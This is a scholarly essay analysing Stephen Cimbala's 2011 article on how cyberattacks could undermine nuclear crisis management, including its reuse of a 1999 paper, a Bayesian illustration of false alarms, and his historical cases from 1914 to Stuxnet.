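# Stephen Cimbala's "Nuclear Crisis Management and 'Cyberwar': Phishing for Trouble?": the argument, its evidence and its reception

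## The 2011 article and the 1999 paper it revises

In Spring 2011 the American political scientist Stephen Cimbala published *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"*, a fifteen-page article on how computer attacks might affect a nuclear crisis. Cimbala (2011) argues that attacking an opponent's information systems during such a crisis could make crisis management fail, meaning the effort by opposing states to protect their interests in a confrontation without letting it become a war. Blinding the enemy is useful in a conventional war, but blinding a nuclear-armed enemy in a crisis may leave its leaders misinformed, rushed and afraid of losing their military options, and so may be "self-defeating".

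Cimbala is Distinguished Professor of Political Science at Penn State Brandywine. According to his profile page, Penn State Brandywine's *Stephen Cimbala*, he earned a first degree in journalism in 1965 and a doctorate in political science from the University of Wisconsin in 1969, and has consulted for US government agencies and defense contractors. His specialties include nuclear arms control and the ending of wars, both long-standing interests. Penn State Brandywine's separate list of the books he edited includes *Strategic War Termination* (1986) and *Ending a Nuclear War* (1988).

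The article appeared in the Spring 2011 issue of Strategic Studies Quarterly, a journal that the US Air Force sponsors. Six of the issue's seven articles concern cyber conflict, and only Cimbala's has "nuclear" in its title. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, opened the issue by complaining that people had rarely discussed anything so important with so little clarity. US Cyber Command had existed for little more than a year. This setting may help explain why Cimbala put "cyberwar" in the title of an article that mostly discusses what he calls information warfare.

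### The concepts

Cimbala uses "information warfare", or "infowar", as a broad term for exploiting the content or processing of information to one's advantage and denying an opponent the same. He calls the definition "expansive, and permissive". It covers both cyberwar and netwar, terms he borrows from John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who developed them at the research organization RAND.

In *Cyberwar and Netwar*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1995) use "cyberwar" for military operations that depend on information, which means disrupting the enemy's communications and knowing a great deal about the enemy while the enemy knows little about you. Their model is the thirteenth-century Mongol army, whose mounted messengers kept commanders hundreds of miles apart in daily contact, so cyberwar in the original sense did not require a computer. Netwar takes place between societies, and its target is what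 a population "knows or thinks it knows about itself and the world around it". A year later, in *The Advent Of Netwar*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1996) tied netwar more closely to terrorists, criminals and militants who organize as leaderless networks. Cimbala follows the later emphasis, treating cyberwar as mainly the business of states and netwar as mainly that of non-state actors. His category of cyberwar is much wider than hacking, which is all the word may suggest to a reader today.

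Cimbala relies on Patrick Morgan, a theorist of deterrence, to identify when a confrontation becomes a crisis. Morgan (2009), in *General deterrence*, defines general deterrence as a situation in which one of two opponents would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, while the other maintains forces and issues warnings. This can go on for decades. Cimbala argues that a crisis begins when "immediate" deterrence fails, meaning that one state has identified a specific hostile intent in another, the two have exchanged threats, and each must decide how to respond.

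The label is slightly inaccurate. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) describe the same moment as the failure of general deterrence and the start of immediate deterrence, because each side is now trying to make the other back down. In their usage, immediate deterrence fails only if somebody attacks. Cimbala's argument depends only on his description of the moment, but a reader who takes "failure" literally will think the crisis is lost as soon as it begins and there is nothing left to manage.

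The systems at risk include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which leaders detect an attack and direct nuclear forces. Cimbala calls the wider military systems C3 or C4ISR. The longer abbreviation adds computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

How serious an interruption to these systems would be depends partly on how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons. Launch on warning means firing them when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The Russian Federation's (2024) published nuclear deterrence policy still leaves room for launch on warning, listing "reliable information" about a ballistic missile launch against Russian or allied territory among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. If leaders are prepared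 to act on warning, corrupted sensor data could trigger a nuclear launch.

Predelegation is authority that leaders give military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It protects a state against an enemy who strikes the leadership first. But when a commander loses contact with the capital, the decision may pass to someone who has less information than the leaders and is more afraid.

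### An argument from 1999

Cimbala had already published almost all of the 2011 article's central reasoning in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare* (1999) gives the same definition of information warfare and the same account of a crisis. It lists the same four requirements for managing a crisis: clear communication, reduced time pressure, a face-saving exit, and accurate perception of the other side. It also describes the same four ways information warfare could undermine them.

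Long passages in the 2011 article and the 1999 paper match sentence for sentence. They share the same historical examples, including the mobilization plans of July 1914 and the American U-2 aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They also share quotations from Keith Payne, Bruce Blair, Robert Jervis and Alexander George, all writers on deterrence and crises. The 2011 article repeats unchanged an endnote that describes computer viruses attacking files on "floppy disks or hard drives".

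The opening of the 2011 article, which warns of an "entirely unforeseen and unwelcome hybrid" of nuclear and information weapons, comes from a late section of the 1999 paper headed "Caveat: Two Hardy Perennials". Cimbala does not mention the earlier paper in the text or in any of the 28 notes, so readers could not have learned from the article that its core dated from the Clinton years. Academics often rework their own material, and Cimbala used the "hybrid" passage again in a later paper, *Nuclear Crisis Management in the Information Age*.

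Most of his edits to the shared passages are cosmetic. A few deserve attention:

| Subject | 1999 paper | 2011 article |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a conventional enemy awareness of the battlefield | "The objective of infowar" | "The objective of cyberwar" |
| A crisis between states with both nuclear and advanced information weapons | May never happen | Did not happen during the Cold War |
| Influence of nuclear weapons on decisions in a crisis | "not so dramatic as has been sometimes supposed" | "not easy to measure or document" |
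| Crippling a nuclear-armed enemy's intelligence and command systems | "at best a necessary" condition for managing the crisis | "possibly at variance with controlling conflict" |
| Doing so under some crisis conditions | "simply unwise" | "self-defeating" |

Cimbala changed only the vocabulary when he replaced "infowar" with "cyberwar" in the 2011 article, and he used "infowar" again in the next sentence. He also gave the passage on the four disruptions a new heading, "Cyberwar plus Nuclear Crisis Management", but still wrote about information warfare under it.

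In 1999 Cimbala allowed that crippling command systems might be a necessary step towards managing a crisis, though far from a sufficient one. By 2011 he thought it might work against control of the conflict. He also added a sentence conceding that none of the Cold War crises he draws on involved the combination he is warning about.

### What Cimbala dropped

The largest cut is a section headed "Nuclear Weapons Will Not Go Away". In 1999 Cimbala disputed some analysts' view that precision weapons and superior battlefield information had made nuclear weapons obsolete. He gave four reasons. Russia still had thousands of warheads, and its weak conventional forces and underfunded warning systems pushed it towards first use and prompt launch. The other established nuclear powers showed no sign of disarming. India and Pakistan had tested weapons in May 1998, eight years after coming close to war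 over Kashmir. And terrorists or criminal groups might get hold of a bomb.

The 2011 article could safely drop the argument that nuclear weapons still existed and mattered, since few readers by then needed persuading. But dropping the point about Russia's warning systems weakened the article. A state with poor sensors is presumably easier to confuse, which bears directly on what an information attack might do.

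The same cut removed the paper's one piece of direct evidence that a state might deliberately answer an information attack with nuclear weapons. At a conference in Moscow in September 1995, a Russian analyst, V. I. Tsymbal, said that Russia "retains the right to use nuclear weapons first" if an enemy attacked its information systems, initially against whatever had carried out the attack and then against the country responsible. This was one analyst's speech, which Cimbala quoted second-hand from an article by Timothy Thomas, so it is weak evidence of what the Russian government would have done. But Tsymbal was describing deliberate escalation, in which a state chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. Without the quotation, the 2011 argument rests almost entirely on inadvertent escalation, in which acts not meant to cause nuclear use lead to it anyway, often because the other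 side misreads them.

Official Russian policy now contains a narrower counterpart to Tsymbal's claim. It lists, among the conditions for possible nuclear use, an enemy strike on vital governmental or military sites whose disruption would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The clause does not mention cyberattack, but it also does not limit "strike" to explosives.

Cimbala also made two smaller cuts to material on how Moscow might behave. The first removed a quotation from Stephen Shenfield on the Soviet theory of crises, which permitted a low risk of war in everyday foreign policy but gave overriding priority to avoiding war once a crisis had begun. If Soviet leaders followed that rule, it would have restrained them in a crisis, which counts against Cimbala's argument. The second removed the question "What do we think the Russians will do when their bunkers go bonkers?" In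 1999 he had answered that the outcome depended on people's training and military culture as well as on hardware.

### What Cimbala added

The new material begins with doubts about "cyber deterrence", the hope of preventing cyberattacks by threatening to punish the attacker. Cimbala points out that attackers can hide who they are, route attacks through unwitting third parties, and repeat them almost indefinitely, so lessons from nuclear deterrence carry over poorly. Hayden makes a similar point in his commentary in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that deterrence assumes the defender knows who attacked, and in cyberspace the defender often doesn't. Cimbala also worries that civilian officials may not understand what their military "cyber samurai" are doing.

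Cimbala then suggests that the top leadership may be a poor target for a cyberattack in a nuclear crisis, because advanced nuclear powers have lines of succession and delegated military authority. An attacker might gain more by hitting civilian infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems, some of which the armed forces also use.

In the new passage, Cimbala presents delegated authority as a safeguard against an attack on the leadership. This fits awkwardly with a passage from 1999, a few pages later, in which predelegation is one of the ways broken communications could lead to nuclear use. Both can be true, but Cimbala does not reconcile them. He also does not explain how a blackout or a banking failure would contribute to the four disruptions, which concern leaders, commanders and warning networks.

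In the 2011 article, Cimbala adds recent examples, including Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2010, and the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, in which cyberattacks accompanied land and air operations. He also adds the possibility that outsiders might interfere in other countries' crisis, for example Japanese or Chinese hackers during a war between the two Koreas, and perhaps provoke a war between the rivals. He imagines WikiLeaks-style leaks exposing a government's force planning or its leaders' personality flaws during a confrontation.

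The most substantial addition comes near the end, where Cimbala considers what happens if crisis management fails. Information attacks could make a nuclear war harder to limit and to stop, particularly if it began ambiguously, with a detonation of unknown origin or a conventional strike that looked nuclear. He then asks why governments would not hold back from information operations in a nuclear crisis, and answers that each side needs to get inside the other's networks to learn whether and when it will use nuclear weapons, and perhaps to obstruct their use. Each side also needs to tell the other, reliably, that it would prefer to step back. Cimbala calls these missions "somewhat opposed" and does not offer a way to reconcile them. This is the best passage in the new material because it explains why states might run the risk even if they accepted the rest of his argument.

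Cimbala had written about that theme before, though it was new to this text. *Information warfare and nuclear conflict termination* (1998) lists five ways in which information warfare could hinder efforts to end a nuclear war. For instance, it could make it harder for heads of state to communicate accurately and make armed forces less likely to comply with a ceasefire.

Despite the subtitle, "Phishing for Trouble?", the word "phishing" appears nowhere else in the article. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Cimbala does not discuss how an attacker would get into a nuclear command network by that or any other method. His main example starts with "Suppose one side plants a virus or worm", which assumes that the attacker has already completed the difficult technical step of getting in.

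### Why the dates matter

Cimbala had worked out the four disruptions by 1999, so he cannot have derived them from Stuxnet, Georgia or WikiLeaks. He drew them from Cold War scholarship on crises and on the failings of military organizations. In another 1999 article, *Accidental/Inadvertent Nuclear War and Information Warfare*, he made the closely related claim that "infowarriors" could make accidental or inadvertent nuclear war more likely. The *Parameters* paper and the 2011 article are best counted as one argument published twice.

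Cimbala's argument predates both Stuxnet and the Georgian war. Later events can test an argument better if they had no part in shaping it, but neither of these was a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. To make them relevant, Cimbala has to ask readers to suppose that Iran already had the bomb or that Georgia had already joined NATO.

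## Four requirements of crisis management and how cyberattack undermines them

Cimbala describes crisis management as both competition and cooperation. Each side wants to win the confrontation, but neither can prevent war alone, so each benefits when the other's leaders are well informed and in control of their forces. He pairs each of his four requirements with a way information warfare could undermine it.

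### Clear communication

Each side has to tell the other how it sees the situation, even if they disagree, and the message has to arrive undistorted. Cimbala gives the example of a worm in one side's communications network that alters its messages during a crisis. Side A means to signal "resolve", but side B receives "yield". B presses on and meets resistance it did not expect, while A thinks B understood the warning and decided to ignore it. Cimbala does not specify who planted the worm, and the example works either way. If B planted it, hoping to make an attack by A harder to organize, then B's own weapon has misled B.

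Corrupted data is probably least likely to reverse a message's meaning. Random damage tends to produce gibberish or silence, which people notice. Governments also repeat their messages through ambassadors, speeches and troop movements, so a worm would have to corrupt several channels at once or strike when nobody had time to check. Cimbala points out that messages can fail even when the equipment works perfectly, because governments misread each other's values and goals, so secure networks would meet only part of the requirement for clear communication.

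Leaders also need to communicate with their own commanders. Suppose they have authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, and a cyberattack then clogs or cuts the links between them. A commander could decide, without disobeying any order, that those conditions have been met. The leaders know the situation is less desperate than that, but they don't know what the commander believes and cannot correct it.

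This danger was greater on the American side than on the Soviet side. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer who became a leading critic of US nuclear procedures, describes declassified documents in which successive presidents gave conditional launch authority to senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. Soviet leaders refused to do the same, Blair (2014) writes, and instead dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. Cutting Moscow's links to its commanders might therefore have prevented it from launching its weapons. But one scenario that RAND researchers give for a mistaken Russian launch involves a false indication of attack from the automated system.

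Cimbala also imagines a US ballistic missile submarine during the Cold War that comes under attack and loses contact with Washington. Its officers might have jointly decided to launch "in the absence of contrary instructions". He cites no source for this, and it stretches the idea of predelegation, since a submarine's captain is not an admiral. The example depends more on whether the missiles had code locks, which block a weapon until someone enters the right code. According to a secondhand account by the World Socialist Web Site (2007), US submarine missiles had none until a commission recommended them in 1991, and the Navy had fitted them all by 1997. If that is right, a Cold War crew could have fired without a code from Washington, though whether any crew would have is a separate question. With the locks in place, the example had lost much of its force by 2011.

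### Enough time to decide

Leaders under time pressure may escalate only because they wrongly think time has run out. Cimbala adds that meeting a deadline can displace the purpose the deadline was supposed to serve, and cites the mobilization timetables of July 1914 as an example.

Cimbala's boldest claim is that information warfare will "almost certainly" increase the time pressure on leaders. An attack may shorten the time available, or it may only make leaders feel that they have less. He expects "enormous" panic at the possible loss of military options once leaders find false data or noise in their command systems. Leaders who may soon be unable to command their nuclear forces have a reason to act before that happens.

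Cimbala's example is the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for nuclear war during the Cold War. President Eisenhower approved the first version in 1960 (National Security Archive, 2019). The plan relied on weapons arriving at precise times and doing a calculated amount of damage to each class of target. Timing mattered partly because one US nuclear explosion could destroy other US missiles as they arrived, an effect called "fratricide". Cimbala writes that if an attacker had corrupted even part of the command network, US forces might have struck some targets twice and hit friendly military or civilian sites by accident.

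All of this would happen after the order to launch, which makes the SIOP an odd example of time pressure. Cimbala presumably means, but does not say, that leaders who knew how delicate the plan was would want to use it before the damage spread. But the same knowledge might make a president hesitate to order an attack that could hit friendly territory. Cimbala assumes that leaders who lose confidence in their systems will hurry, but he gives no evidence that they are more likely to hurry than to delay.

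### A face-saving way out

Each side should be able to offer the other's leaders a way to retreat without humiliation, as Kennedy did for Khrushchev over Cuba. Cimbala expects the victims of an information attack to be bad at devising such an offer, because staff whose networks are full of junk ask their operators poor questions, and the operators, if they answer at all, fall back on standing procedures.

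Cimbala draws on James March and Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions. Even in ordinary offices, people tend to take the first option that meets their minimum standards. In a nuclear crisis that option may well be military, because armed forces prepare plans in advance, while diplomats often have to improvise a concession.

This is plausible, but the requirement is to leave the opponent a way to retreat, and damage to the victim's thinking is a slightly different problem. The two problems coincide when the victim is the side that needs to offer the retreat. An attacker who may want a way out later therefore has a selfish reason to leave the other side's staff able to think.

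### An accurate view of the other side

Intentions and capabilities can both change during a crisis, so each side has to keep revising its picture of the other. Military alerts make this hard because a state raises its alert level to show that it is ready to fight if attacked and will otherwise hold back, but a state preparing to strike first would also ready its forces. Cimbala adds a problem from Alexander George, who studied how political leaders control military moves. So many standing orders take effect as a crisis grows that leaders cannot know them all. They may not realize, for instance, that a higher alert can loosen the rules on when their forces may fire.

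Robert Jervis explains that misreading matters so much because the only rational reason to start an all-out nuclear war would be to preempt an attack the other side was about to make. Each side's decision therefore depends on what it thinks the other side expects it to do.

Cimbala says that information warfare can give each side a "flawed" image of the other, but his only illustration is the stray U-2 of 1962, which involved no attack on an information system. A better example would be a state that loses its satellite pictures and can no longer see that the enemy's bombers are still on the ground. A cautious general may then assume that they have left.

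### False alarms and launch on warning

Warning systems can miss a real attack, which Cimbala calls a Type I error, or report one that is not happening, which he calls a Type II error. This reverses the usual statistical labels if the starting assumption is that there is no attack, but other work in this field uses them the same way, including *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the US warning system.

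Cimbala's central point about these errors, that both kinds become more common in a crisis, comes from Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Warning staff learn how the other side's forces behave on an ordinary day, but in a crisis those forces behave unusually.

Launch on warning makes such errors more dangerous because leaders must decide while the reported missiles are still in the air, whereas a state that plans to ride out an attack can wait to see whether any warheads explode. In Physics and Society's *FPS April 2004 Newsletter*, Blair gave flight times of about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and as little as 12 for submarine-launched missiles. Warning crews had several minutes to evaluate the first reports. An officer then had 30 seconds to brief the president on the options, and the president had between zero and 12 minutes to choose one.

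Some US officials had long made the same complaint. In 1979 William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launch on warning. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Its defenders thought it strengthened deterrence. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued that it made attacking US missile fields risky and unattractive for Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, later presidents who criticized the policy still kept it.

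A simple calculation shows how a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm. The numbers are illustrative and are not Cimbala's. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance that sensors detect a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack, then Bayes' formula gives:

chance that an alarm is real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| | Peacetime | Crisis, as leaders see it | Crisis, in fact |
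|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of attack before the alarm (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 48% | about 0.9% |

In 10,000 comparable moments in a crisis, leaders who believe that the chance of attack is 1 in 100 would expect 100 real attacks, of which the sensors would catch 90. They would also expect 99 false alarms, so an alarm would seem almost as likely to be real as false. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, there would be one real attack and about 100 false alarms.

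Leaders make this mistake because their fear of attack is inflated, and worse sensors give them ten times as many occasions to make it. Worse sensors alone would not cause it. If only the error rates changed and leaders kept their peacetime view of the enemy, the chance of attack after an alarm would be less than 0.1%, and they ought to trust the alarm less than before.

A hidden cyberattack could add to the error. Leaders who did not know that someone had degraded their sensors would keep using peacetime error rates. If they also believed the chance of attack was 1 in 100, they would calculate about a 91% chance that an alarm was real, when the true figure was still 0.9%. A second alarm would help only if it came from a source the attacker had not also corrupted.

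Blair used the same formula in 2004 to argue that prior belief was the main safeguard after the Cold War. US and Russian leaders no longer expected the other country to attack, so they would probably doubt an alarm long enough to find out it was false. A serious crisis would weaken that safeguard just as false alarms became more common.

Warning procedures could add to the danger. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled how the United States or Russia might launch on a false alarm. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), they quote Blair's 1993 account of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of missile attack. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and "strategic intelligence", its general estimate of how likely an attack was. Any two of the three justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis, tension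 could raise the intelligence estimate, and a single faulty sensor could then be enough for such a report. A president who was also worried by the tension would in effect count it twice.

Blair also found that NORAD feared sabotage of its sensors so much that it would treat an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. A hacker who only wanted to blind a sensor could have helped set off a false alarm. This is the most concrete link available between a cyberattack and a mistaken launch. Cimbala quotes two other passages from the same book but does not use this finding.

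### Why states might attack anyway

Cimbala recognizes that governments want to get inside an enemy's networks to foresee or obstruct a nuclear strike, but also need those networks to work. An offer to step back is useless if the other side's leaders cannot receive it, trust it and then order their own forces to stand down.

Cimbala treats foreseeing a strike and obstructing one as a single mission, but they conflict with de-escalation to different degrees. A spy who reads messages without changing them leaves the channel intact and might even reassure the spy's own government that no attack is coming. But if the victim finds the intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to read or to sabotage. Planting a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when triggered, conflicts with de-escalation much more directly.

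The choice also depends on what leaders expect to happen next. If they are sure a nuclear strike is coming, obstructing it looks worth almost any risk, but they should leave the enemy's command system alone if they think they can still avoid war. In a crisis they may not know which situation they are in, and some of the evidence they need to find out comes from the networks they are thinking of disrupting.

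Cimbala warns that crippling an enemy's command systems may be self-defeating under "some conditions", but accepts that cyberattack might sometimes help. Against an opponent with few or no nuclear weapons and weaker conventional forces, the United States could use information warfare aggressively at the start without ever mentioning its own nuclear arsenal.

That exception is much safer when the opponent has no nuclear weapons than when it has a few. A state with a small arsenal has more reason to fear losing all of it to a first strike, and may have poor warning of an attack. In the same issue of Physics and Society as Blair's article, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, senior intelligence officers wrongly warned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that the Indian and Israeli air forces were about to strike the test site. Sagan thought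 such a warning could be catastrophic in a crisis.

Cimbala's other qualification is that whether deterrence works in a given case depends more on political than on military variables. The illustrative calculation supports him. Between peacetime and the crisis, the sensors' alarms become about 11 times weaker as evidence, while the leaders' belief that an attack is coming becomes 1,000 times stronger. Better relations between the two governments would therefore do more to prevent a mistaken launch than somewhat better radars.

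### What the argument leaves out

Cimbala shows several ways in which a cyberattack could contribute to nuclear war, but he does not indicate how likely any of them is. He mostly claims that something "can" or "may" happen, so a crisis that ended peacefully would not be evidence against him.

It would be unfair to demand precise figures of Cimbala. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce some and estimated the chance of a US or Russian launch on a false alarm at about 2% a year on average, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Roughly half of the risk came from crises, although crises took up well under 1% of the time in the model, which supports Cimbala's focus on them. But the model's alarms came from ordinary malfunctions and nuclear terrorism, with no separate estimate for cyberattack. There were also no historical cases from which anyone could have estimated the chance that leaders would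 launch on a serious false alarm in a crisis, so the modelers treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

More seriously, Cimbala does not explain how an attacker would get into NC3 to corrupt it. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, states have reasons to penetrate NC3, for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce (attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces) in war, but the difficulties of getting remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Cimbala's scenarios need different kinds of access. Blocking a link or blinding a sensor may be possible from outside, while turning "resolve" into "yield" requires someone to alter messages unnoticed. He does not separate the easier attacks from the harder ones, so a reader cannot tell which to worry about.

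He also offers almost no policy advice, beyond implying that states should think twice. He could have asked whether governments should declare warning systems off limits, keep a crisis channel separate from their military networks, or stop treating a sensor outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues did test some measures. In their model, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, published eleven years after his original article, Cimbala (2022) wrote that the rule book for managing a nuclear crisis in the cyber era still "remains to be written".

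## The historical crises used as evidence

None of the crises in Cimbala's article involved a cyberattack on nuclear command while two nuclear powers confronted each other. Cimbala concedes this for the Cold War, and his newer examples don't include such an attack either. The closest to a real test came fourteen years after he wrote, when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025.

| Case | Nuclear weapons on both sides? | Cyberattack? | Cyberattack on nuclear command? |
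|---|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | No | No | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | No | No |
| Georgia, 2008 | Only Russia | Yes | No |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Not Iran | Yes | No, on a uranium enrichment plant |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None documented |

The older cases are evidence that crises go wrong easily even without cyberattacks. There is no similar crisis with a cyberattack to compare them with, so they cannot be used to estimate how much one would add to the danger. That is one reason later researchers turned to wargames.

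### July 1914

Cimbala uses the outbreak of the First World War, which the historian A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable", to show how military deadlines can determine political decisions. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. In Cimbala's account, leaders in Berlin, St. Petersburg and Vienna came to believe that only prompt mobilization and attack would save them from decisive losses, and their plans were too rigid to allow delay.

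In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how far this is true. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, calls the argument that mobilization cut the talks short "largely correct". Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so every day of Russian preparation made the German plan less workable. Russia began preparing in secret on 24 and 25 July. On 29 July the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had partially mobilized against Austria, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilization later that day, before the diplomacy could make progress.

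His reservation is that the same military measures had started the talks. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing and pressed Vienna only once the risk of war looked real, so without the mobilization there might have been no talks to interrupt.

Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, goes much further and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the order in which the armies mobilized hardly matters. There is also evidence that politicians could overrule the timetables. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, governments in the last days of July gave up some of the advantage of a sudden strike to claim they were fighting in self-defense. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, insisted on keeping his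 troops ten kilometers behind the border.

The case also fits Cimbala's argument poorly because the German deadline was real, and his requirement concerns leaders who wrongly believe that time has run out. German commanders had good intelligence about the Russian preparations, and given the plan they had chosen, they were right that delay hurt them. Russia tried to hide its preparations, and the pressure on Berlin rose because the attempt failed. July 1914 is therefore decent evidence against war plans that make delay dangerous, which is relevant to launch on warning, but it offers little evidence about the effects of corrupted information.

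### Cuba, 1962

Cimbala takes three episodes from the Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Cimbala's first example from the Cuban missile crisis is the deal that ended it. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the Jupiters, medium-range missiles that the United States had stationed with NATO allies. Cimbala adds that Kennedy's circle took some days to see that humiliating Khrushchev would make a settlement less likely. This is his best-supported example, at least for the claim that a face-saving exit matters. The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) also treats the pledge as a real concession that helped keep Fidel Castro in power.

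The two promises probably worked differently. Khrushchev could cite the public pledge as proof that he had protected Cuba, but he could not openly take credit for the secret one. Secrecy mainly kept Kennedy from appearing to trade away his allies' missiles, and a leak at the wrong moment could have wrecked the bargain. Elsewhere in the article, Cimbala imagines "NikiLeaks", a WikiLeaks for the missile crisis, but he does not connect it with the Jupiters, where a leak would have done the most damage.

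Some of Kennedy's advisers favored an air strike and invasion throughout the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Cimbala argues that they might well have prevailed if there had been less time for debate and if Kennedy had not deliberately forced alternatives into the open. That is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of how Kennedy ran the debate. Even with a month to decide, a president who didn't press for alternatives might have chosen the air strike.

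Dobbs's research makes a quick decision look even more dangerous than Cimbala suggests. American analysts badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and failed to identify the bunkers that held the nuclear warheads, although they had photographs of them. Kennedy also did not know that on the night of 26 October a Soviet unit moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

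More time also had drawbacks. The National Security Archive (2008), introducing documents that Dobbs had collected, describes the crisis as "government by exhaustion". By 27 October the State Department's intelligence chief had gone two days without sleep. Longer deliberation also kept two armed forces on high alert for longer, which gave them more time to have accidents, and several occurred on the 27th.

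### The stray U-2

Cimbala's third episode is one of those accidents. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters. Cimbala writes that Moscow "chose to give the United States the benefit of the doubt" and let American fighters escort the plane back to Alaska.

Dobbs's account is less reassuring. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, was collecting radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests near the North Pole when the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars. He flew as far as 300 miles into the Soviet Union. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, but they could climb only to about 60,000 feet, and he was roughly 10,000 feet higher. American fighters reached him only as he was gliding toward an Alaskan airstrip with his engine off.

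So Maultsby was saved mainly by his altitude, not by Soviet restraint. Dobbs published this three years before Cimbala's article, but Cimbala's newest source for the incident dates from 1994.

The two leaders still arguably gave each other the "benefit of the doubt". Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but in the same message he agreed to dismantle the missile sites. When Kennedy heard about the flight and the Soviet fighters, he gave a short laugh and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." Neither leader took the other side's aircraft as the start of an attack. We don't know how either would have reacted if the Soviet fighters had been able to fly two miles higher and reach the American plane.

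Cimbala also wondered why nobody had canceled the flight, and correctly guessed that the reason was bureaucratic inertia. Nobody at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber and missile forces, had considered suspending the air-sampling missions. Another U-2 even set off along the same route after Maultsby.

Other details that Dobbs uncovered support Cimbala's argument better than the ones Cimbala used. Strategic Air Command could follow Maultsby by intercepting Soviet air-defense signals, but did not tell him where he was for fear of revealing the source. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn that the plane was missing until more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. The American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which a pilot could physically fire without anyone else's consent.

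Maultsby also heard an unfamiliar voice on his radio, which used his correct call sign and told him to turn right, a course that would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. Dobbs presumes that the Russians were trying to lure Maultsby in. Maultsby challenged the speaker with a code that only a legitimate operator would know, and when he got no reply, he ignored the instructions. This is the closest thing to an information attack in any of Cimbala's Cold War examples.

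### Georgia, Stuxnet and the imagined cases

Cimbala cites Russia's 2008 war with Georgia while discussing the exception he allows for much weaker opponents. Georgia fits that exception well, since Russia made no explicit nuclear threats, so the war is poor evidence for his warning. He also does not say what the cyberattacks in the war hit or whether they changed anyone's decisions.

Stuxnet struck a nuclear facility, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Cimbala reports a German computer expert's estimate that it may have set back Iran's nuclear program by two years. The Jerusalem Post published that estimate in December 2010, while Iran was reportedly still cleaning up from that year's attack, so it could only have been a rough guess. Cimbala's argument doesn't depend on the figure, because even a two-month delay would have shown that malicious code could damage machinery at a well-guarded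 nuclear site. This partly answers the objection that he assumes attackers can gain access, although wrecking centrifuges in peacetime differs from altering a warning message during a crisis.

The same expert told the newspaper that Stuxnet was "nearly as effective as a military strike" and better in that it caused no deaths and no full-blown war. Cimbala quotes this without mentioning that it counts against his argument, since a cyberattack that replaces an air raid may lower the risk of war. The scenario he presents as dangerous, in which Iran already has the bomb, also requires a crisis with Israel and an attacker nobody can identify.

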